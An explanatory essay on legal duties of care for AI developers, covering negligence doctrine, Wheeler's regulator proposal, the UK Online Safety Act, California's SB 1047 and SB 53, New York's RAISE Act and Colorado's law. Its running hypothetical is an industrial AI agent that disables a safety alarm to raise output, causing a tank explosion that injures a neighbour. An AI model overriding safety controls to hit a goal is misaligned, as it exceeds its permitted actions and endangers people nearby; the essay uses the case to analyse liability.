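# A Statutory Duty of Care for AI Developers

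## What a duty of care means in negligence law and in statute

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, and doctors owe one to their patients. In the United States and Britain, the duty comes mostly from the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. People enforce it by suing for negligence, the tort (a civil wrong) of causing harm by breaching that duty. A statutory duty of care is one that a legislature writes into an act. The act also specifies who owes the duty, which harms it covers, and who enforces it.

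AI developers in the United States already owe the common-law duty. Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The proposals for a statute build on that duty and take their vocabulary from negligence. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws on the common law to argue for a general duty backed by a regulator. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed narrower duties tied to catastrophic harms.

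### Duty

To win a negligence suit, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that chemical plants use to run their control software. At one plant, the agent switches off a pressure alarm while adjusting settings to raise output. A tank bursts, and the blast injures a woman who lives across the road.

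She has never bought anything from the developer. In the nineteenth century that would have been a serious obstacle, because courts often held that a supplier owed a duty only to the other party to the contract, a rule lawyers call privity. They usually cited the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), in which a man who had contracted to provide a mail coach was not liable to someone hurt when it broke down.

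Cardozo's opinion in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) removed most of that obstacle in New York. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel made of defective wood crumbled, the car collapsed, and MacPherson was thrown out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. Earlier New York decisions had already let people outside the contract recover for a mislabelled poison, a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. Cardozo drew a general rule from them. If a thing is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, the maker must make it carefully, regardless of any contract. Buick's argument would have protected only the dealer, who was almost certain not to ride in the car. Cardozo wrote that the court had put the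 source of the obligation "in the law."

A torts textbook quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) credits *MacPherson v. Buick* with having "substantially abolished the privity rule" for negligence. But Cardozo required the danger to be probable, not merely possible, and left open whether a component maker owes a duty to the final user. He held that Buick, as the seller of the finished product, had to carry out simple tests of its own, even though the wheel supplier had a good reputation and, as the dissenting judge pointed out, had sold Buick 80,000 wheels with no earlier case of defective wood.

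The developer of the plant agent is in roughly the same position as Buick. If it built the agent on another company's foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on very broad data), it cannot simply rely on that company's reputation. Whether the foundation model's developer also owes the neighbour a duty is a harder question, closely related to the one Cardozo left open. Unlike the plaintiff in MacPherson, the neighbour never used the product, but the modern duty still covers her. A company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an analysis in Lawfare explains.

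The duty is much narrower for non-physical harm. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that causes a child severe distress through sexualised conversation. He argues that under existing US doctrine neither victim would have a negligence claim, even against a careless developer, because negligence law protects people from purely economic or emotional injury only in limited circumstances. He proposes that judges widen the duty, guided by what the law already forbids humans to do.

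### Breach

A developer breaches its duty when it fails to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same circumstances. The burst tank does not prove a breach. Fathom's *Do AI developers have a duty to keep* notes that plenty of risky conduct is not negligent; a defendant is liable in negligence only for risks that were foreseeable and unreasonable to run. The neighbour therefore has to identify something the developer should have done differently, such as adding a safeguard that prevents the agent from changing safety settings. Under strict liability, by contrast, even a careful defendant is liable, and product liability, which covers defective products, is strict in part.

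The best-known test for whether a precaution was necessary comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 a group of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker's propeller, leaked and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

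B < P × L.

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, applied his formula without figures. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear part of the loss from the sinking.

The test compares a safeguard's cost with the reduction in expected loss it brings. Suppose the safeguard for the plant agent costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million, a saving greater than the cost, so reasonable care requires the safeguard. If the safeguard cuts the chance only to 1.5%, it saves $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, and the developer may leave it out. Comparing the $4 million with the whole $10 million expected loss would wrongly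 make the weaker safeguard compulsory too.

The break-even point is a reduction of 0.8 percentage points ($4 million divided by $500 million). An expert who estimates 0.9 points and one who estimates 0.7 will give a court opposite answers, and for a new kind of agent there may be no accident record to show who is right. The size of the loss matters just as much. At $1 billion, the half-point safeguard saves $5 million and becomes mandatory. The formula cannot supply these estimates, but it is a good way to organise the argument and shows which number the parties dispute.

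In practice, courts use more familiar evidence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, consulted in early 2026 on a draft statement on how English law treats harm from AI. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that, in the draft, the taskforce expected judges to rely on experts and industry guidance, and to consider data quality, testing, guardrail design and whether anyone should have used AI for the task.

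Industry practice, then, is persuasive evidence but not conclusive. The developer of the plant agent might argue that none of its competitors installs such a safeguard either. Hand (1932) rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and a gale sank two of the barges. Forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers, and only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with them. The court still held the tug owner liable. Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

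People quote that passage as the rule that custom is no defence. It is good law, but the case is a weaker precedent than the quotation suggests, because Hand also found that there was "no custom at all" about receivers. Some tugs had them and some did not, so he did not have to overrule a settled practice. Fifteen years later, in the barge case, he accepted that harbour custom might properly decide whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night. For the plant agent, the strongest evidence would be that a competitor already uses the safeguard, which would show that it is available and affordable. The same reasoning can also apply to people who do *not* use AI. In its statement, the taskforce accepts that a professional may fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI, as Frank and Costa report in *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (2026).

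The claimant has to prove that all this is more likely than not. Ramakrishnan expects that people hurt by egregious AI behaviour will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but he worries that the cost of finding it will lower settlements and deter some from suing. He would let a jury infer breach from the malfunction alone. In the neighbour's case, the jury could then infer breach from the fact that the agent switched off an alarm.

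### Causation and damage

The neighbour must next show that the blast would not have happened but for the breach. If the plant's staff had been ignoring the pressure alarm for months, a safeguard that kept the alarm on might have changed nothing, and her claim against the developer would fail.

Causation is harder to establish when a third person does the damage. In the example, a hacker might deliberately instruct the agent to disable the alarm. According to the summary of the taskforce's final statement in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, misuse by independent bad actors breaks the chain of causation and the developer is not liable. The statement, which Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates to 7 July 2026, is guidance and does not bind any court.

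American law is less settled. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse they foreseeably enable, but he does not think they should always be liable either. A model that teaches programming well will eventually teach someone who then steals from a crypto wallet, and liability for every such theft would push developers to withhold a useful model. US courts have set similar limits for older trades, ruling for example that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold a driving licence.

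Damage is the simplest element. If an engineer at the plant notices that the alarm is silent and shuts the tank down before it causes any damage, the neighbour has no claim, however careless the developer was.

### What a statute can change

A legislature can change nearly every part of this. The common law imposes a duty on everyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk, including the plant operator, but a statute can impose one only on developers, or only on those above a certain size. The legislature can also choose which harms count. SB 1047 addressed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", its term for mass-casualty or very costly events. The proposed federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as Ramakrishnan cites it, would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users". On its face, that wording would not protect the neighbour, who was not a user, but it might cover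 a distressed chatbot user who has no claim at common law.

A statute departs furthest from negligence when it lets a public authority act before anyone is hurt. A regulator with that power could order the developer to test whether its agent overrides alarms, and could delay sales until it had done so. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best foundation for AI tort law but thinks it inadequate alone, partly because it gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers. A company that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence for a future claimant.

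A statute also determines who can go to court to enforce a duty. California's SB 243 of 2025 gives people injured in certain ways by companion chatbots the right to sue under the statute, known as a private right of action. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would rely on the Federal Trade Commission to enforce its duty of care.

Even an act without a private right of action can help an injured person, through a doctrine called negligence per se. In most US states a claimant can prove breach by showing that the defendant violated a safety statute. The reasoning, in CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, is that the legislature has already specified the standard of care and the court may borrow it. The commentary to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1501 NMRA* (2025), a model jury instruction, lists four conditions:

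- the statute prescribes certain actions or defines a standard of conduct;
- the defendant violated it;
- the claimant belongs to the class of people whom the statute protects;
- the harm is generally of the type that the legislature meant to prevent.

Porat (2009) notes that the last two conditions bar victims outside the protected class even when the defendant could foresee their injuries. In the old English case *Gorris v Scott*, a shipper ignored a rule that sheep on board must travel in pens, and a storm swept the sheep into the sea. Their owner could not rely on the rule because its purpose was to stop disease from spreading. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of US law, also excuses a defendant who took reasonable care in trying to comply with the statute.

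The wording of the act therefore matters a great deal. If it required developers to test industrial agents for alarm overrides, and this developer had run no test, the neighbour would have her proof of breach and could move on to causation. If it required only reasonable care, it would give her almost no help, since she could prove a violation only by proving negligence in the usual way. Some courts would not apply the doctrine to such a general requirement, and many apply it only to laws with criminal penalties, according to BARBRI's *Torts Quick Tip*. A legislature can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the act what a violation proves. It can also help defendants by including a safe harbour that treats a firm as compliant if it follows a stated code.

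Several of these choices depend on whom the developer owes the duty to. In Arizona, statutes that protect the public at large, rather than a particular class of people, do not set the standard of care in tort, although vLex's *Negligence Per Se* adds that the state's courts often define the class broadly. If the developer owes the duty to the state, the attorney general or a regulator can penalise it for selling an untested agent even if no tank ever bursts, but the fine goes to the government and does not cover an injured neighbour's hospital bills. If the developer owes the duty to injured people, she can recover those bills, but only after the explosion and only if she can afford to sue. One statute can create both duties. If it creates only the duty to the state, her compensation depends on whether the legislature has left her common-law claim in place.

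## The case for a general duty overseen by a regulator

Tom Wheeler wants Congress to put the duty of care into a statute and create a federal agency that turns it into specific rules. He developed the idea for internet platforms before he applied it to AI. In *The Root of the Matter*, Wheeler (2018) looked to the common law for rules to govern the digital economy. In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) designed the agency. Phil Verveer was the first lead counsel in the government case that broke up AT&T, and Gene Kimmelman was a consumer advocate who had also worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division.

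The duty of care in their paper makes anyone who sells goods or services responsible for trying to identify and mitigate the harmful effects. They argue that nobody holds the large digital companies to this duty, so the companies write their own rules and other people bear the consequences. They favor a regulator largely because courts act slowly and only after the damage is done. In antitrust, the field they examined most closely, the government filed a complaint against American Express in October 2010 and the Supreme Court decided the case in June 2018. Detailed regulation of the kind that once governed telephone companies can act earlier, but it dictates how a company must work and goes out of date when the technology changes. A duty of care concerns only the outcome, so a regulator can apply it to products that nobody had imagined when Congress passed the act.

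In June 2023 Wheeler extended the argument to AI in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months after ChatGPT, and he thought existing agencies could not keep up with that pace. He also wanted the rules to vary with the risk, because AI in a video game needs less supervision than AI that could threaten critical infrastructure. In his view, oversight begins with the duty of care, which a company can face legal action for breaching. Transparency, safety and responsibility matter too, but he calls them "only ideals" until regulation turns them into expectations.

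He also describes the duty as a "do no harm" expectation, which is stricter than negligence law. Under the Hand formula, a developer may leave out the $4 million safeguard because it costs more than it saves. The 2020 wording, under which a firm must *attempt* to identify and mitigate harm, is closer to reasonable care. Congress would have to choose between the two versions, because the first would require that safeguard and the second would not.

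In *Techlash*, Wheeler (2023) put the proposal in historical context by comparing today's technology companies with the industrial giants of the late nineteenth century. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Wheeler credits antitrust law and regulation with easing that era's inequality and market concentration, and wants similar tools now.

### How the agency would write a code

Suppose that industrial AI agents have begun to override safety alarms, as in the chemical plant example. Under the 2023 plan, the agency identifies the problem and sets a deadline for a code. It publishes a report, which Wheeler calls the "prosecutor's brief", that documents the behaviour and suggests remedies. A group of experts from industry, civil society and government then drafts the code, which might require developers to test for alarm overrides and lock their agents out of safety settings. The agency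 approves the draft or edits it line by line, and can then enforce it. An advisory group monitors the results and looks for new problems, and the process starts again.

Under the 2020 paper's timetable, a Code Council, half from industry and half representing the public, has up to six months to investigate and recommend a code. The public then has up to three months to comment, after which the agency adopts, amends or rejects the draft by majority vote and explains why. The agency can also bypass the council and propose a rule itself. Wheeler and his co-authors consider that power essential, because companies often recognise the need for a rule only when a regulator threatens to write one without them.

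The process would take nine months plus the agency's own review, for which the paper sets no limit. That is quick for a federal rule but slow for AI, since a developer could release several new models before the alarm code took effect. The general duty matters most during this period, because the agency could prosecute violations of the statute itself as well as violations of a code. It could act against a developer that knew about the overrides and did nothing, even before a code existed. If the act contained only a power to make codes, the agency would have to wait. The drawback is that the developer would face a penalty under a standard that nobody had yet spelled out.

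In the 2020 design, the agency could issue injunctions and impose fines. People harmed by a violation would also have a private right of action. They would have three years to bring a claim, either before the agency or in a federal court. The neighbour injured by the burst tank could therefore use the same statute to recover her hospital bills. The 2023 article mentions only enforcement by the agency, so she would have to rely on the common law.

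### FINRA, NERC and the alternative of licensing

Wheeler cites two American precedents, both bodies that write rules for their own industries under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokerage firms. It files proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the more instructive example. The power industry founded it in 1968, and for decades it issued voluntary policies. After the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, Congress called for mandatory reliability standards, and the federal energy regulator chose NERC to write and enforce them.

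One of the three people who wrote the 2020 paper had seen the same weakness in the mobile phone industry. He helped negotiate its voluntary consumer code, and every company had a veto in the process. Later, as a regulator, he asked the industry to add a provision on unlocking phones. All the major companies followed it, but some of the others did not.

These examples are good evidence that an industry can draft binding rules under supervision. They are weaker evidence for a duty of care, because neither NERC nor FINRA works by spelling out such a duty. NERC's subject is also easier, since engineers broadly agree on what a blackout is, while a group drafting a code for chatbots would first have to agree on what counts as harm. Supervisors can also be lax. A government audit that Wheeler and colleagues cite found that the SEC's oversight of FINRA had varied and needed strengthening.

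By the summer of 2026 the AI industry was proposing something similar. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) set out Google's plan for an industry-backed, federally overseen organisation that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). An article in Lawfare also supports the FINRA model, treating AI risk as a collective action problem.

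Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, replies that the US Constitution is an obstacle to such a regulator. Courts let a private body help to regulate only if a government agency keeps the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. This objection applies less to Wheeler's plan than to a copy of FINRA, because his Code Council would only make recommendations and a federal agency would decide.

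The main alternative to codes in 2023 was licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked senators in May for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability. Wheeler compares a federal licence to a moat around a castle. It adds costs for newcomers and moves competition out of the market and into a government office where large companies have political influence. He allows that some form of licensing may have a role. But his doubts are about competition, and he does not weigh licensing's advantage for safety, which is that the developer must satisfy the agency before it goes ahead. An agency that enforces codes could insist on that only if a code required it.

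Competition has since become central to his writing on AI. In February, in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he put fair access to computing power and models ahead of safety evaluation and auditing, arguing that nobody can audit a system they cannot access. He wrote that regulating what models do matters but "is not the essential governance problem". In March, in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, called for enforceable obligations and an expert federal agency. In July, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he urged governments to accept the AI companies' offer of common standards, provided that governments and civil society help write them and that they are binding.

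None of these three articles uses the phrase "duty of care". The 2020 paper paired that duty with a *duty to deal*, which requires whoever controls an essential service to offer it to everyone impartially. Wheeler's emphasis has shifted towards the duty to deal, but he still objects to voluntary schemes. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticised the president's accord with AI companies in October for leaving them free to define their own oversight.

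### What the railway fires show

In the 2020 paper, Wheeler and colleagues illustrate the duty of care with the steam railway. Locomotives threw out hot cinders that set fire to barns and hayricks, and they write that the duty obliged railways to anticipate and mitigate such fires. They cite no case, but their account, though incomplete, is correct. Nineteenth-century courts held railways liable for neglecting precautions such as spark arresters, the screens that caught cinders in the chimney.

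However, the duty did not protect farmers very well. Sparks escaped even from well-kept engines, and a railway that had taken reasonable care usually owed nothing for the fire, as an English appeal court held in *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway* (1860). A careless railway could also avoid paying for much of the damage. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), the company negligently set fire to its own woodshed, and the fire spread to a house 130 feet away. New York's highest court held that the damage to the house was too remote for the railway to be liable.

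Some states therefore went further. Massachusetts made railways strictly liable for fires in 1840. Missouri did the same in 1887, requiring a railway to pay for any property its engines set alight, however careful it had been. In *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway v. Mathews* (1897), the US Supreme Court upheld the Missouri statute against the company's claim that it took property without due process of law. Justice Gray wrote that where neither side is at fault, a legislature may put the loss on the company that "creates the peril for its own profit". The statute also gave the railway an insurable interest in the property along its line, so that it could insure against the loss. Parliament followed with the more modest Railway Fires Act 1905, which gave farmers up to £100 for burnt crops without proof of negligence.

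This history supports Wheeler's broad claim that legislatures may hold a new industry responsible for the dangers it creates. It gives weaker support for a duty of care, since lawmakers who wanted farmers compensated replaced that duty with strict liability. It gives no support for a regulator, because the farmers enforced both rules in court. A modern equivalent of the Missouri statute would make the developer of the plant agent pay the injured neighbour even if the developer had installed every sensible safeguard.

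There is still a case for a regulator where compensation would come too late or exceed what the company could pay. But railway fires are a poor guide to such harms, because most burned only one farm.

### The British version

Workplace safety is a better precedent for a duty that a regulator enforces before harm occurs. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, built on it in a proposal published through the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity, in 2018 and 2019. They wanted Parliament to impose a statutory duty of care on social media companies, enforced by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Their main model was the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to keep their workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". This general duty covers all hazards without listing them. Codes of practice supply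 the detail, and inspectors can stop dangerous work before an accident. Woods and Perrin reasoned that a social network is like a workplace because a company designs it and can make it safer by changing the design instead of judging every post.

The 1974 act sets a stricter standard than the Hand formula. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under that test a developer would probably have to install the $4 million safeguard, because a cost 1.6 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. But workers cannot sue for breach of the act's general duties, and injured workers mostly rely on the common law.

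The government adopted the idea of a single duty in a white paper of April 2019. Its draft bill of May 2021 contained several duties instead, and Parliament kept that structure in the Online Safety Act 2023. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Those that children are likely to use must also assess and reduce the risks to children. Other duties cover matters such as complaints and record-keeping. Ofcom writes codes of practice, and a company that follows them is treated as complying with the duties they cover. A company may use other measures, but it must be able to defend them.

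The main reason for the split was that the act deals with speech. A social network that is too cautious deletes lawful posts, a problem that doesn't arise when a factory owner spends too much on safety. Critics of the white paper objected that a general duty to prevent harm would push companies to remove anything that might upset someone. Companies also wanted to know what the law required before they faced very large fines. Tying the duties to criminal offences and to defined kinds of content harmful to children partly met both complaints. A further duty on lawful content harmful to adults remained so contentious that ministers dropped it in November 2022.

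Duties this precise can leave a new kind of harm uncovered. For AI, the case for accepting that gap depends on the product. The main British objection to a general duty concerns restrictions on speech, so it would apply to a rule about what a chatbot may tell a distressed user, but not to a rule against industrial agents overriding alarms.

Only Ofcom can enforce the safety duties, because the act gives injured users no private right of action. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a service blocked. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the main duties to children in July. By January 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms, but its fines in 2025 were small and fell on minor companies. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October for failing to answer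 a request for information. In November it fined the operator of a site that makes fake nude images £50,000 for having no proper age checks. In December it imposed its largest fine of the year, £1 million, on the pornography company AVS Group, also over age checks.

Those cases concerned specific obligations that are easy to check, so they reveal little about how Ofcom would judge whether a company had done enough about a risk it could foresee. Ofcom's investigation of X, opened in January 2026, raised that harder issue. People had been using X's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and Ofcom set out to establish whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and taken appropriate steps to prevent it.

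Ofcom could investigate X because people were sharing the images on a social network. It had explained in guidance of November 2024 that the act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, or if the chatbot searches multiple websites. The act also requires services that publish AI-generated pornography to check ages. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, without searching the web, could fall outside the act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by using the Crime and Policing Bill to bring all chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content. This change is still much narrower than Wheeler's duty. It would not cover the plant agent, whose fault lies in what it does to the machinery, or a chatbot that harms a user through a lawful conversation.

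Australia has stayed closer to the original Woods and Perrin proposal. A review of its online safety law by Delia Rickard, a former consumer regulator, recommended a single overarching duty of care for online services. In November 2024 the government promised to legislate for a "digital duty of care", and a draft followed in 2026. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, with the eSafety Commissioner as the regulator. This would test a general duty more directly than the British act does, but it is still a draft and has no enforcement record.

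## The case for a narrower duty in SB 1047 and later AI bills

A legislature can also impose a narrower duty, requiring only a few companies to take reasonable care against a short list of disasters. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The argument for it is that compensation for harms such as a biological attack would come too late and could exceed everything the developer owns. A company that could never pay for the worst outcome has too little financial reason to prevent it. The largest developers had already publicly promised to test their models for such dangers, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also wanted to make that promise enforceable.

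A narrow duty also avoids most of the trouble over speech that the British government ran into. A duty to prevent mass casualties gives a developer no reason to stop its chatbot from discussing upsetting subjects.

### Which models and harms SB 1047 covered

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A start-up could therefore build a product on someone else's large model without falling under the bill.

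"Critical harm" meant any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
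- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The last item leaves the list open, but the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The chemical plant example shows how much this leaves out. If the burst tank injures one neighbour and wrecks one building, the accident is not a critical harm. If it causes $500 million of damage, it might count as one, but only if a human who switched off the alarm to raise output would have committed one of the specified crimes. Even then, the agent's developer would have no duty under the bill unless it had trained a very large model itself or spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one.

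The bill also has a gap that looks like a drafting error. It extended a developer's duties to "derivatives" of its model, but its definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less, so on a literal reading the definition may not cover the resulting copy. The developer would still have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests addressed such modifications.

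### Reasonable care and the ban on release

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer would have had to follow that protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and then "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

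A separate clause banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike the duty of care, which concerned the developer's conduct, the ban depended on the danger that remained afterwards. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives real help with making a pathogen, tries every known safeguard, and finds that none works. It has taken reasonable care over safeguards, but it still may not release the model. Negligence law could reach the same result by treating the release itself as careless, though usually only after people had died. The ban also covered use inside the company for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the developer could not keep the model for its own staff to use in other work.

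A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so it offered no safe harbour. A developer could match all its competitors and still lose, much like the tug owner without a radio. The credit for rigorous investigation is the most useful of the four because it partly offsets the incentive not to investigate, which Ramakrishnan criticises in ordinary negligence law.

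### What the attorney general could do

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaching these duties. The bill allowed civil penalties for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if the harm was not "critical". The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. These sums are small next to a $500 million disaster, but the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

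Before any harm occurred, the attorney general's main remedy was an injunction. The text did not limit injunctions to harmful or imminently dangerous violations, so on its face the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release that breached the ban, or to make a developer write the protocol it had failed to write. But a developer that skipped its tests would have faced no civil penalty if no harm or imminent danger resulted. The attorney general would also have had to learn of the problem in time. The bill required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, gave the attorney general access to unredacted protocols and audit reports, and protected employees who disclosed violations.

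The bill gave an injured person no private right of action for breach of these duties, but it preserved her existing claims, so the neighbour could still have sued for negligence.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Until August 2024 the bill was stricter, requiring a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This meant having good grounds for confidence in the result, though not certainty. A developer that had run every available test would still have fallen short if the tests could not supply those grounds, whereas under the later standard of reasonable care, running them might have been enough. In practice, the change moved much of the burden of scientific uncertainty from the developer to the state, because the attorney general would have had to show that the developer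 was careless or the risk unreasonable.

AI companies pressed for a softer bill, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the most detailed case. In a July 2024 letter, it asked the legislature to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm occurred. Companies would write their own safety plans, and after a catastrophe a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Wiener accepted much of this. He said the August amendments met the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. He defended the new standard as one the common law had defined over centuries.

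The same amendments removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements, dropped a proposed new agency, and confined most penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The last change probably mattered more than the new wording, because it removed the penalty for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, since the final text kept the ban on release and the injunction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

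### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, chiefly because of its scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

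His point about small models has some force. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing thresholds, but not the $100 million minimum, which would have changed only with inflation. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, V3, and put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. But this supports a wider duty, or a threshold based on what a model can do, rather than no duty at all.

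Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is weaker, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever its developer offers it, and the duty of care covered only critical harms. The audits and paperwork, however, would have applied to a covered model whatever its customers did with it. Newsom did not argue that reasonable care was the wrong standard.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

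Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the duty of care. Under the law, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

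SB 53 is slightly more than a disclosure law, because a developer must comply with its own framework. A developer that promises to test whether its model can help someone make pathogens, and then skips the test, breaks the law. But the act contains no general requirement that the promises be adequate, so a developer can publish a modest plan, carry it out and release the model. Under SB 1047, a weak protocol would have counted against the developer in court, and the developer could not have released a model that remained too dangerous.

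New York also narrowed its bill, but later in the process. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed that prohibition but still require developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state kept a statutory duty to make a frontier model reasonably safe, although developers in both still owe the common-law duty.

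### Discrimination and children

Colorado came closest to putting a duty of care for AI into operation. Its SB 24-205, of May 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Supporters reasoned that a rejected applicant usually cannot see how the software reached its decision, and so can hardly prove discrimination without help. The act also included a softer form of safe harbour, under which a developer that met the documentation requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

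Businesses objected to the cost, and in 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the duty had applied, the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law based mainly on notice and disclosure. Colorado's experience is therefore evidence about the politics of such a duty but not about its effects.

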